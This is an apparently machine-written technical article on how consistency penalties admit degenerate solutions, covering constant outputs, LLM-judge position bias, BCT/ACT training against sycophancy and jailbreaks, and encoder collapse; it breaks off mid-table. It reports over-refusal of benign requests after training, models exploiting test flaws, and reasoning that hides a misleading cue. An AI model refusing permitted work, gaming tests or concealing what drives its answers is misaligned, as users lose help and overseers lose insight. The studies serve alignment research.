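# Degenerate solutions created by consistency regularisation

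## What a consistency penalty is and why a constant output satisfies it

Consistency regularisation is a family of methods that train machine-learning models with a consistency penalty. This penalty is a term in the training objective that grows with the difference between a model's outputs on inputs meant to be equivalent, such as two crops of one photograph, two wordings of one question, or the same two answers in either order. It is easy to apply because it needs pairs of inputs but no labels. Researchers have used it to train image classifiers, encoders (networks that turn an input into a list of numbers for later use) and AI judges (models that evaluate other models' answers).

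A model that returns the same output for every input satisfies the consistency penalty perfectly, and so does a model that follows some stable feature unrelated to the task. Both are degenerate solutions because they satisfy the penalty while carrying little or no information about what they should measure.

### The objective

Let f stand for the model, a function whose parameters training adjusts, and let (x, x′) be a pair of inputs that the designer regards as equivalent. The output f(x) may be a single grade, a list of class probabilities or a longer vector. Training looks for parameters that make this sum small:

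total loss = task loss + α × mean of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

The task loss compares outputs with labels or other outside targets. The consistency penalty averages the squared difference between paired outputs over all the training pairs, and the weight α sets how much it counts relative to the task loss. If a grader gives 8 to one wording of an answer and 6 to another, the squared difference is 4, and with α = 0.1 that pair contributes 0.4 before averaging. At α = 0 only the task loss remains. Some methods have no task loss, so the penalty is the whole objective unless the designer adds something else.

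### Where the idea came from

Siamese networks, which consist of two copies of one network with shared parameters, date from the early 1990s. In *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network*, Bromley, Guyon and colleagues (1994) trained one to check signatures written on a tablet. Each copy turned a signature into a feature vector. In half of the training pairs, both signatures were genuine, and training pushed the two vectors to point the same way. The other half paired a genuine signature with a forgery or another person's signature, and the vectors had to point in opposite directions, so a constant output would have failed on every one of those pairs.

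The penalty in its present form comes from semi-supervised learning, where a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016) observed that a network with random elements can classify the same image differently on different passes, although the image has only one class. They passed each image through the network several times, with random changes to the image or the network, and penalised the squared differences between the predictions. With 100 labelled handwritten digits, the error rate fell from 5.44% to 0.76%. Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, used two passes and wrote the objective almost exactly as above, with a weight that changes during training. Later variants kept the squared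 difference but made one of the two predictions more stable. As *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) explains, the second prediction can change rapidly during training, so the Mean Teacher method computes it using a running average of the network's parameters.

Consistency is also desirable for a theoretical reason, though this concerns a slightly different quantity. In *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (NeurIPS 2023), Johnson and Zhang define inconsistency as the average difference between the outputs of models produced by training the same network several times on the same data with different random choices. They define instability as the change in average outputs under a fresh training sample. Their theorem bounds the expected generalisation gap, which is the loss on new data minus the loss on the training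 data. In its simpler form the bound is 2γ√(D·I/n), where D is inconsistency plus instability, I measures how much the parameters depend on the training data, n is the number of training examples and γ is a constant of the loss function.

Johnson and Zhang's experiments supported the link. In ten combinations of data set, network and training scenario, they used inconsistency to predict the gap with an error between 0.09 and 0.27, where a value near 1 is very poor. The sharpness of the loss around the trained parameters, a common alternative measure, gave errors between 0.21 and 0.98. Penalising disagreement between two networks trained side by side also reduced the error rate from 4.33% to 3.95% on one image benchmark with 4,000 labels.

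This result does not carry over directly to paired inputs, since Johnson and Zhang compare two models on one input and a consistency penalty usually compares one model on two inputs. A model can also have a small generalisation gap and still be useless. A training procedure that always returned the same constant function would have zero inconsistency and zero instability, and its expected gap would be zero because it would do equally badly on training data and new data. Something other than consistency therefore has to lower the training loss.

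### Constant outputs and connected pairs

Suppose that f(x) = c for every x. Then f(x) − f(x′) = c − c = 0 for every pair, and the penalty is zero, which is the lowest value a mean of squares can take. This holds for any choice of pairs and any α. Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, warned that minimising distances over similar pairs alone will usually produce this collapsed solution. They added a term that pushes dissimilar pairs apart until they reach a set distance.

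Adding another loss term does not always rule out constant outputs. Sajjadi and colleagues saw that their predictions might be trivial without labels, so they added a second loss that rewards putting all the weight on a single class. But a network that assigns every image to class 3 with full confidence minimises both terms, so the labelled images are still needed to rule it out. Designers of new methods still check for constant solutions. *PerturbJEPA* (2026), a method for predicting how cells respond to perturbations, comes with a proof that its added regularisation term is at least a fixed positive amount when the outputs are constant. A value below that amount proves that the outputs in a batch vary, but does not show what they vary with.

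The constant function is the simplest member of a larger set of functions with zero penalty, which can be described using a graph. The graph has a point for each input and an edge between the two members of each training pair. Up to a scaling factor, the penalty is the sum over all edges of (f(x) − f(x′))². *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) gives the standard argument about such sums. No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero, which means f has equal values at the two ends of every edge. Therefore f has a single value on each connected component, meaning each set of points joined by paths of edges. If the graph has k components, a zero-penalty f is determined by k values, one for each component. For vector outputs, the argument applies to each coordinate separately.

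Theorists still use this construction to analyse learning from altered inputs. In *Consistency of augmentation graph and network approximability in contrastive learning* (2025), the points are altered copies of the data, and each edge's weight is the strength of the connection.

The consequence is easy to miss, because nobody has to declare two very different inputs equivalent for the penalty to equate them. Take five answers to the question "At what temperature does water boil?":

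1. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at lower temperatures higher up.
2. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at other temperatures higher up.
3. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at other temperatures elsewhere.
4. Water boils at about 100 °C in some places and at other temperatures elsewhere.
5. Water boils at different temperatures in different places.

A hurried annotator, or a program that generates paraphrases, might accept each step as a small rewording, even though answer 1 is good and answer 5 gives the reader almost no information. If the training set contains all four neighbouring pairs, a grader with zero penalty must give answers 1 and 5 the same grade.

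If the penalty only has to be small, rather than zero, grades can vary more along the chain. Grades of 10, 7.5, 5, 2.5 and 0 give a mean squared difference between neighbours of 6.25, while a single drop, as in 10, 10, 0, 0, 0, gives 25. In general, the penalty for a difference Δ between the ends of a chain of n links is lowest when the difference is spread evenly, which gives a mean of Δ²/n². A grader whose grades change gradually along a long chain of tiny changes therefore incurs little penalty. The penalty falls mostly on sharp distinctions between near neighbours, which a grader needs when one changed word can make an answer false.

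The same mechanism is useful when paired inputs don't differ in ways that matter. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that consistency can recover the true classes under two assumptions about the data. First, each class must be well connected, meaning that any subset holding at most half of the class has a neighbourhood larger than itself by some factor above 1. Second, neighbouring inputs must rarely belong to different classes, an assumption that the boiling-water chain violates. For learning without labels, Wei and colleagues also had to require that the classifier give each label to enough examples, since otherwise a constant classifier would be an optimal solution. Even with this requirement, the classifier learns which examples belong together but not which name goes with each class.

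### Sameness and reversal

TheKind of consistency described so far requires the output to stay the same, f(x) = f(x′). A judge that compares two answers has to meet a different condition. If it prefers answer A when A is shown first, it should still prefer A when A is shown second, so the position it prefers has to change. Let J(A, B) be +1 if the judge prefers the answer shown first, −1 if it prefers the one shown second, and 0 for a tie. Consistency then requires J(A, B) = −J(B, A).

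Many language models often fail this swap test. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports violation rates on 1,120 answer pairs of 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen model and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. The eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in model responses, had a mean error of 31.4% under the same kind of swap.

A penalty that requires the output to reverse when the order is swapped excludes more constant outputs than one that requires it to stay the same. A judge that always picks the first option fails because it gives +1 in both orders, but one that always declares a tie still passes because it gives 0 in both orders and 0 = −0. *LLMAdBench* makes this explicit by defining a stable judge as one that reverses its A and B decisions after the swap and keeps its ties.

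*The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses a small calculation to show what swapping the order of two answers can and cannot detect. Verdicts run from +2 (the first-shown answer is much better) to −2. Each verdict is the sum of a preference q between the answers, which changes sign when they are swapped, and a position bias b, which stays the same. So q is half the difference between the two verdicts, and b is half their sum. The table applies this to four imaginary judges in a case where answer A is both better and longer.

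| Judge | Verdict, A first | Verdict, B first | q | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "first is much better" | +2 | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Always "tie" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The longer answer wins | +2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| The better answer wins | +2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Reversal requires b = 0 but allows any q. The decomposition simplifies by treating the five verdicts as evenly spaced, but it picks out real differences between judges. Of three judges in *The Format is the Filter*, two tracked quality with a small bias towards the second slot, while a bias towards the first slot dominated the third judge's verdicts.

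Probabilities behave in the same way. *DIAL* (2026) models a judge by giving each answer a score and adding an order effect to the difference in scores. If all scores are equal and the order effect is zero, the probability of preferring either answer is 0.5 in both orders, and reversal holds exactly. *SCOPE* (2026) restates reversal as a kind of sameness, in which a reliable judge should give answer A a similar probability of winning whichever position it has. In this version too, 0.5 is the only constant that passes, since a judge that always gives the first slot 0.7 gives A 0.7 in one order and 0.3 in the other.

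### Three kinds of degenerate solution

A constant solution gives the same output for every input, as when a grader gives every answer 7 out of 10. Training collapses when it ends in such a solution.

In a partly collapsed solution, the outputs still vary, but along fewer directions or over a narrower range than the task needs. For example, a grader might give hopeless answers 6 and all others 7. Partial collapse is harder to see when the outputs are vectors. Meta AI's *Understanding dimensional collapse* describes an encoder that had partly collapsed even though its training explicitly pushed different images apart. About 30 of its singular values, which measure how far the outputs spread along each independent direction, had dropped to zero.

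A model can give consistent outputs by following a stable rule unrelated to quality, such as "the longer answer wins". Its outputs can vary widely, so a check for constant outputs will not catch it. By the graph argument, a model with zero penalty can follow any feature that has the same value at both ends of every edge. Hadsell and colleagues produced an example with images of handwritten 4s and 9s, some of them shifted sideways. They first paired each image with its nearest neighbours by pixel distance. Shifted copies are far apart by that measure, so the graph split into disconnected parts and the outputs formed five clusters according to the shift. When they added pairs linking the shifted copies, the grouping by shift disappeared.

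Adding more pairs can remove an irrelevant feature from the set of zero-penalty solutions. But each new pair also requires two outputs to be equal, and a carelessly chosen pair requires the same output for a good answer and a bad one.

### Whether training gets there

Training may not reach a degenerate solution even if one exists. Whether it does depends on the other terms in the objective, the model and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters step by step). In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2020) trained an image encoder that collapsed when the gradient (the signal that directs each adjustment) flowed through both sides of the comparison, but learned useful features when it flowed through only one.

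Training on some labelled examples does not always prevent a degenerate solution. Laine and Aila started the weight of the penalty at zero and raised it gradually over the first 80 passes through the data, so that the labelled examples dominated early training. They found the slow rise very important. When the weight rose too fast, the network easily got stuck in a degenerate solution, with no meaningful classification of the data. This is probably because an untrained network has not yet learned useful distinctions between inputs, so giving them all similar outputs is the quickest way to reduce the penalty. A fast rise and a slow rise can end at the same weight, and so with the same objective and the same set of possible solutions.

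## What the penalty costs when the model also has labels or fixed targets

Labels usually keep a model from producing a constant output, but the penalty still changes what the model learns. The task loss and the penalty generally have different minima, so training reaches a compromise that depends on the weight α. A linear model with two inputs can be solved by hand and shows what is lost in this compromise.

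### A linear grader

Suppose the true score of an answer is s = a + b. The two parts are independent, with mean zero and variances of 0.2 and 0.8, so b accounts for four fifths of the variation in quality. For example, a might stand for whether the answer has the requested format and b for how sound its reasoning is. The grader reads a exactly. It reads b with an error e of variance 0.25, and a rewording of the answer produces a new, independent error e′. The outputs on the two wordings are:

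f = w₁a + w₂(b + e) and f′ = w₁a + w₂(b + e′)

The task loss is the mean squared difference between f and s:

0.2(w₁ − 1)² + 0.8(w₂ − 1)² + 0.25w₂²

In the penalty, a and b cancel. What remains is w₂(e − e′), which has a mean square of 0.5w₂². Since w₁ does not appear in the penalty, its best value is 1 for every α. Setting the derivative of the total loss with respect to w₂ to zero gives:

w₂ = 0.8 / (1.05 + 0.5α)

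| α | w₂ | Mean squared disagreement | Correlation between paired outputs | Correlation with true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.009 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |

With a small penalty (α = 1), the disagreement falls by more than half, while the correlation with the true score drops by less than 0.02. The task loss is flat around its minimum, so a slight change in w₂ barely raises it but immediately lowers the penalty. At α = 10, the paired outputs correlate at 0.98, which makes the grader look very reliable, but it has lost much of its information about quality. In the limit, it grades format alone, and its correlation with the true score is √0.2 ≈ 0.45, the correlation between a and s.

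If there is enough compute, averaging the grader's reading of b over two wordings is a better way to reduce the disagreement. This halves the error variance. With no penalty, the grader's best correlation with the true score rises to 0.94 and its disagreement falls to 0.19.

In this example the stable feature a is part of the true score, but the penalty would favour any other stable feature just as much. Suppose the grader also sees the answer's length, and rewording doesn't change it. Length contributes nothing to s, but it has a correlation of 0.5 with b because careful reasoning tends to take more words. If length has variance 0.8 and is independent of a and of the reading errors, the best weights are w₂ = 0.6/(0.85 + 0.5α) for b and 0.5(1 − w₂) for length. Increasing α from 0 to 10 cuts w₂ from 0.71 to 0.10 and raises the weight on length from 0.15 to 0.45.

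The grader now uses length instead of the reasoning in the answer. A feature with no correlation to the true score would get no weight at any α, since it would only add to the task loss. Labels therefore exclude stable features that are unrelated to quality in the training data, but not features that usually accompany quality, such as length. A grader that relies on length will overrate a weak answer that someone has padded.

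### Score shrinkage and costless agreement

If we remove a, the true score is b alone. The formula for w₂ stays the same, but w₂ now multiplies the whole output. Every grade moves towards the average by the same factor, so the ranking of the answers does not change, and the correlation with the true score stays at 0.87 for any finite α. Multiplying the outputs by a constant undoes the shrinkage.

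Rounding makes the loss permanent. Suppose the grader gives whole-number grades centred on 5, with two grade points per unit of output, and the outputs are normally distributed. The share of answers that get a 5 rises from about 25% with no penalty to about 93% at α = 10. This is a partial collapse, even though the ranking was intact before rounding.

The trade-off disappears when the perturbation preserves the information. If rewording leaves the reading error unchanged, so that e′ = e, the paired outputs agree for any choice of weights and the penalty is always zero. In the original example, the correlation with the true score then stays at 0.90 for every α, and the penalty does not correct the error.

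Unlike the linear grader, a neural network can learn to estimate b more accurately. The penalty then favours features that rewording changes less, which is presumably how Sajjadi and colleagues' digit classifiers improved. The harm shown in the table comes from disagreement that the model cannot remove in this way.

### Pairs whose true scores differ

So far, the two wordings have had the same true score. Suppose instead that the rewording changes b itself by a random amount of variance v. The penalty becomes w₂²(0.5 + v), so it penalises a real change in quality exactly as it does a reading error. If the rewording also changes a, by an independent random amount of variance u, the penalty reduces the weight on a to w₁ = 0.2/(0.2 + αu). At α = 10, a variance of only 0.05 cuts w₁ from 1 to 0.29, even though the grader reads a without error.

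*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines this kind of excessive invariance in image classifiers. Most robustness research had dealt with tiny changes to an image that alter the model's prediction when they should not. Tramèr and colleagues studied small changes that alter the correct label but not the prediction, and found that defences against the first problem made the second worse.

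Some of the classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues tested came with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size could alter the prediction. They found changes below that size that, according to human labellers, moved the image into another class. The classifier was then guaranteed to keep its original prediction, even though the correct label had changed. They attributed such classifiers to features in standard data sets that predict the label and are too robust, which is the role a plays in the linear grader. Text can have the same problem, since adding "not" can make a true answer false.

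### Chat models that copy their own clean answers

Developers of chat models use consistency training against misleading cues in prompts. It targets sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's stated view even when that view is wrong, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model complies. Both cases involve a clean prompt, such as a plain multiple-choice question, and a wrapped prompt that adds the cue, such as a remark that the user likes answer A. Training teaches the model to treat the wrapped prompt as it already treats the clean one.

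Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a version that works on the model's output, known as BCT. It has three steps:

1. The model answers the clean prompt, before any consistency training.
2. The developer stores this answer y and pairs it with the wrapped prompt.
3. Training raises the probability that the model gives y in response to the wrapped prompt.

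No step needs a correct label. Training against one form of biased reasoning also reduced eight others that the training data did not contain.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, added activation consistency training, or ACT. It compares activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes at each layer for each token (a word or part of a word). Write θ for the parameters in training and θ₀ for their initial values. The two losses are:

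BCT loss = −log p_θ(y | wrapped prompt), where y comes from p_θ₀(· | clean prompt)

ACT loss = mean over layers and positions of ‖h_θ(wrapped prompt) − h_θ₀(clean prompt)‖²

Here p is the probability of a reply and h is the activation vector. In both losses the clean side is a fixed target, so training adjusts only the response to the wrapped prompt to match it. BCT stores the target as text, while ACT computes it with the initial parameters and blocks the gradient through it.

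With fixed targets, a constant output no longer minimises the loss. In ACT, the best constant is the average of the target activations, and its loss equals their variance, which is zero only if all the targets are identical. In BCT, suppose the clean answer is A for half the questions and B for the other half. A model that gives each clean answer a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, while the best constant gives each letter a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. In general, the gap in BCT loss between the best constant and the best possible model is the mutual information between prompts and targets, which measures how much knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the target.

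The protection weakens if the developer keeps recording new targets from the trained model. Suppose the linear grader at α = 0 produces targets from one wording, and a second grader learns to match them from the other wording. The second grader's best w₂ is 0.76 times the first's, because it cannot predict the first grader's reading errors. After one round, the correlation with the true score falls only from 0.90 to 0.89. After five rounds, each using targets from the latest grader, the correlation is 0.73. Irpan and colleagues record their BCT targets once, from the initial parameters, and make a single pass through the data.

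### Results on sycophancy and jailbreaks

Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help. They ran the small model Gemma 2 2B on wrapped questions and replaced its activations on the prompt with those from the clean version. The share of answers that avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86%, but only to 65% when they replaced activations at a single layer. When they then trained the model to match activations at every token position, its behaviour diverged, so they restricted the loss to the text at the end that both prompts share.

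For sycophancy, the training questions came with a user's preference for a wrong answer, and the evaluation questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues trained separate copies of each model. The table gives percentages for two of their five models.

| Model | Training | Avoids sycophancy | MMLU without cues | Successful attacks (ClearHarm) | Benign requests answered (WildJailbreak) |
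|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 67.8 | 81.4 | 76.4 | 97.1 |
| | ACT | 80.1 | 83.3 | 56.3 | 100.0 |
| | BCT | 79.5 | 82.3 | 11.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 86.0 | 90.3 | 67.8 | 98.1 |
| | ACT | 86.7 | 87.8 | 52.2 | 95.2 |
| | BCT | 89.2 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 73.1 |

The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally well, with few side effects. BCT was far more effective against jailbreaks, but it also made Gemini refuse a quarter of the benign requests. On XSTest, a second set of harmless requests that look harmful, the share answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9%.

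The training data probably explains much of this. Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when clean and answered when wrapped, so every target was a refusal. The refusals vary a little in wording, but they carry almost no information about which requests the model should answer. A model that refuses everything therefore comes close to minimising the loss, even though the targets are fixed.

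The benign tests overstate the damage for ordinary users, since their prompts (86 in one test and 105 in the other) were chosen for their resemblance to harmful ones. Irpan and colleagues also report that other training settings gave smaller safety gains with less damage. They expect that adding harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data would solve the problem. This would restore variety to the targets, but they did not test it.

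### Matching other parts of the network

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared BCT and ACT with two new methods. MLPCT matches the activations inside the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. AttCT matches the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The clean side is again fixed, because the original model computes it and training adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

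Further tests used other kinds of misleading context. Persona prompts contain biographical facts that lead the model to adopt a figure's identity. Prefill attacks supply the beginning of the model's reply. In a third test, the model's answers are rejected over 20 turns, after which Gemma models often produce text that resembles distress. The table shows one result from each setting.

| Training | Sycophantic bias remaining (fraction) | Alignment score with harmless personas (0–100) | Extra compliance due to prefill, Gemma (%) | High-distress replies at turn 20 (%) |
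|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 90 | 36 | 62.4 |
| BCT | 0.78 | 100 | 0 | 0.0 |
| ACT | 0.04 | 96 | 80 | 89.6 |
| MLPCT | 0.19 | 60 | no figure for MLPCT alone | 88.8 |
| AttCT | 0.019 | 98 | 36 | 84.8 |

The internal targets almost removed sycophantic bias on held-out questions like those used in training. On a broader sycophancy test, where 50% would mean no sycophancy, the average rate fell only from 90% to between 78% and 84% across the four methods. The models had learned to ignore one kind of cue but kept much of their tendency to agree.

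MLPCT is the clearest case of suppressed benign behaviour. After training on facts about one harmful historical figure, the model no longer adopted any of the 44 personas in the test, but its alignment score with harmless figures fell from 90 to 60. It scored exactly 60 for all 20 harmless figures, whereas the untrained model's scores had ranged from 65 to 100. Each score rests on only six replies, but the identical scores suggest that the replies no longer depended on which harmless figure the prompt described. BCT also scored the same for every figure, but at 100. Gautam and colleagues conclude that only BCT both blocked the personas completely and kept the model able to engage constructively with biographical context.

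An internal penalty can be zero from the start, as with prefill attacks, which insert text at the beginning of the model's reply. A language model processes text from left to right, so the inserted text cannot change the activations on the prompt. The original model therefore already satisfies the penalty while remaining vulnerable, and training has nothing to correct. BCT does better because it acts on the predictions after the inserted text.

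ACT nevertheless made results worse in this setting. The attack's effect on Gemma rose from 36% to 80%, and a Llama model's MMLU accuracy fell from 59.4% to 50.6%. Gautam and colleagues found that MLPCT alone also degraded the model's performance, and they give an attack rate only for MLPCT combined with BCT. A penalty of exactly zero could not have caused this damage, so another part of the training procedure presumably did. Even for BCT, they added a small loss on refusal examples to prevent a collapse into uniform compliance.

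In the repeated-rejection setting, it was hard to find positions to compare. If the comparison covers only the opening question, the model satisfies the penalty trivially. If it also covers the later turns, most of the text has no counterpart in the clean prompt, and many internal states satisfy the penalty without producing calm replies. BCT avoids both problems by specifying the reply.

BCT's success here had a side effect. When the prompt placed biographical facts about a dangerous figure after the question, the trained model's average alignment score fell from 77.8 to 48.0. Gautam and colleagues think the model had learned to cooperate under pressure, including when asked to play a role. It is unclear whether the model also became more willing to help with harmful requests, because they report the same change, from 0.49 to 0.87, as a rise in successful attacks in one table and a rise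 in refusals in another.

The two studies also report different results for BCT as a defence against jailbreaks. On ClearHarm attacks against Gemma 3 27B, Irpan and colleagues saw the success rate fall from 76.4% to 11.0%, while Gautam and colleagues saw it rise from 49% to 51%. In the later study, AttCT lowered the attack success rate on most of the five models but raised it from 6% to 27% on one small Qwen model. The studies used different training data and adjusted different sets of parameters, so the earlier study's large effect may depend on details of its set-up.

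### Copying the whole reply

A clean reply never mentions the misleading cue, because the clean prompt does not contain one. BCT therefore also trains the model not to mention the cue. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this on two models that write out their reasoning. On questions where the cue still changed the answer, the BCT-trained models mentioned it substantially less often than the original models did, which made its influence harder to see.

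Their alternative requires consistency only in how often the model shows a chosen behaviour. Suppose the model picks the user's suggested answer in 40% of replies to the wrapped prompt and 5% of replies to the clean one. If T is 1 for a reply that picks the suggested answer and 0 for one that does not, each reply to the wrapped prompt gets a reward of −(0.40 − 0.05)(T − 0.40). That is −0.21 for picking the suggested answer and +0.14 for not picking it, whatever else the reply contains.

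This method reduced bias on kinds of cue outside the training data at least as well as BCT, without significantly reducing how often the models mentioned those cues. One of the two models did mention the trained cue less often. The method needed 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but it sampled 128 replies to each version of a question.

The clean rate in this method comes from the model being trained, so it can drift. Imran and colleagues describe an optional reward that would anchor it, but their experiments relied instead on a separate penalty for moving away from a fixed copy of the model.

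### Wrong and missing clean answers

A fixed target rules out a constant solution, but the target can still be wrong. BCT and ACT reach their minimum when the model reproduces its response to the clean prompt, whether or not that response is correct. Accuracy also depends on where the targets come from. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on stored answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

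Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when a model already behaves badly on clean prompts. They first trained models to be sycophantic and then applied the two methods, with 20 runs of each. ACT raised sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and lowered it in only 2 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points on average but lowered it in 7 runs, a split compatible with chance. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from the earlier results to how the models behaved before the methods were applied. Irpan and colleagues' models usually gave good answers to clean prompts, whereas these models often gave sycophantic ones, which then became the targets.

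Other bad behaviour declined. In models trained to exploit flaws in a test instead of doing the task, ACT reduced these exploits by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces behaviour that is stable across prompts and weakens behaviour that is not. As evidence, they found that a small and a large model differed about ten times as much in their exploits as in their sycophantic replies. This compares two models, so it is only indirect evidence about how one model responds to paired prompts.

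Irpan and colleagues avoided copying unsafe behaviour by filtering out prompts whose clean versions the model handled badly. The filter relies on an outside judgement about which answers are good, so it partly replaces labels.

Some biases have no clean prompt to use as a target. Chua and colleagues give the example of position, since answer options must appear in some order. A judge that compares two answers has the same problem, because neither order is neutral. The method of Imran and colleagues can handle such cases by pulling the rates for all versions of a prompt towards their average. But then there is no fixed target, so any rate satisfies the penalty as long as it is the same for every version.

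## Collapse in encoders trained without labels

An encoder that learns without labels has no task loss and no recorded answers to copy. In the simplest form of this training, the developer alters an image twice, for example by cropping it and shifting its colours, and trains the encoder to map the two views to nearby vectors. The vectors need to carry information about the images to be useful for later tasks, such as classifying images, but the objective does not reward this.

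### How the gradient reaches a constant

Take an encoder that reads two features of an image and outputs the vector (w₁x₁, w₂x₂), with both weights starting at 1. Altering the image adds independent noise to each view, with variance 0.25 for x₁ and 0.01 for x₂. The original features cancel when we subtract one view's vector from the other's, so the penalty is:

0.5w₁² + 0.02w₂²

The gradient is w₁ for the first weight and 0.04w₂ for the second. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies w₁ by 0.9 and w₂ by 0.996. After 50 steps, w₁ is about 0.005 and w₂ about 0.82, so the outputs vary almost entirely along the second feature, which is a partial collapse. After 1,000 steps, w₂ has also fallen to about 0.02, and the encoder returns nearly the same vector for every image. The gradients do not depend on how much the features differ between images. Only a feature that the alterations leave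 completely unchanged would keep its weight.

Many methods rescale every vector to length 1 before comparing views. Shrinking the weights then achieves nothing, and the vectors have to turn towards a common direction instead. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, analyse this by splitting each vector into the average o over all images and a remainder r that is particular to the image. For views a and b of one image, the pull on the first vector is:

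(o + r_b) − (o + r_a) = r_b − r_a

The term −r_a removes what distinguishes the image from the average, and r_b restores some of it. Because the two views agree only partly, r_b usually restores less than −r_a removes. If r_b were 0.8r_a on average, the net pull would be −0.2r_a, towards the common average. Zhang and colleagues trained on the average part and the remainder separately, and in each case the part they trained on came to make up a larger share of the vectors.

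### Pairs that must differ

The oldest remedy, which Hadsell and colleagues used in 2006, adds pairs of inputs whose outputs must differ. By 2020 its usual form was a contrastive loss known as InfoNCE. It works like a multiple-choice test, in which the encoder has to make a view more similar to its partner than to views of other images:

loss = −ln [ exp(s(z, z₊)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(z, zⱼ)/τ) ]

Here z₊ is the partner's vector, and the sum runs over all candidates, including the partner. The similarity s is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the positive number τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count.

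A constant encoder makes all the similarities equal, so with 256 candidates the fraction is 1/256 and the loss is ln 256, or about 5.5. If instead the partner has similarity 1, the others have similarity 0, and τ is 0.1, the loss is about 0.01.

In a small experiment with one randomly chosen other image per view, Zhang and colleagues found that the loss works by pushing every vector away from the common average, rather than by pushing particular images apart. The full method reached an accuracy of 36.2%. When they kept only the average part of the other image's vector, which provides this push, accuracy rose to 47.4%. When they kept only the part particular to the other image, the encoder collapsed completely.

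Contrastive losses require comparing each image with many others. Chen and He note that SimCLR, a well-known contrastive method, needed batches of about 4,096 images to work well. Some of those images will show the same kind of object as the image they are compared with, but the loss pushes their representations apart anyway. Contrastive losses also do not rule out partial collapse, since Meta AI's encoder with some 30 vanished singular values was trained with one.

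### Variance and covariance terms

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, replaced comparisons between images with demands on the statistics of a batch. Let Z and Z′ be the output vectors for the two views of every image in the batch, each vector having d numbers. The loss is:

25·s(Z, Z′) + 25·[v(Z) + v(Z′)] + [c(Z) + c(Z′)]

- s is the consistency penalty.
- v is the average over dimensions of max(0, 1 − √(variance + 0.0001)), which penalises a standard deviation below 1.
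- c is the sum of squared covariances between different dimensions, divided by d.

A constant encoder has no variance and no covariance, so s and c are zero. Each variance term is 1 − √0.0001 = 0.99, and the weighted total is 49.5.

The covariance term penalises partial collapse. If an encoder copies one number with variance 1 into all 8,192 outputs, the variance terms are zero. But every pair of outputs has a covariance of 1, so each covariance term is d − 1 = 8,191.

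The choice of the standard deviation over the variance matters when an encoder has nearly collapsed. If its outputs have a standard deviation of 0.01 and this increases slightly, the square root in v rises about 0.7 times as fast as the standard deviation, while the variance rises only 0.02 times as fast. A penalty on the variance would therefore give the encoder almost no push to recover, and Bardes and colleagues warn that its outputs would collapse.

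These demands apply to the outputs of the expander, an extra network that developers discard after training. Developers keep the encoder's output, the 2,048 numbers that are fed into the expander. This output cannot be the same for every input if the expander's outputs vary, but the loss decorrelates its numbers only indirectly.

### A predictor and a stop-gradient

About six months before VICReg appeared, Chen and He had trained an encoder that avoided complete collapse although no term in the loss penalised it. Their method, SimSiam, passes the vector from one view through a small network h, the predictor, before comparing it with the vector from the other view:

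loss = −½ cos(h(z₁), sg(z₂)) − ½ cos(h(z₂), sg(z₁))

The stop-gradient, sg, makes the optimiser treat a vector as a fixed target, but only for a single step, because the next step recomputes the vector with the updated encoder. If the encoder returns a constant and the predictor leaves it unchanged, both cosines are 1 and the loss is −1, its lowest possible value, so the constant remains an optimal solution.

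Chen and He removed components one at a time. The table gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses the encoder's vectors to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Guessing would give 0.1%. Batch normalisation rescales each number in a layer using its average and spread over the batch.

| Variant | Accuracy (%) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 67.7 | Outputs stayed spread out |
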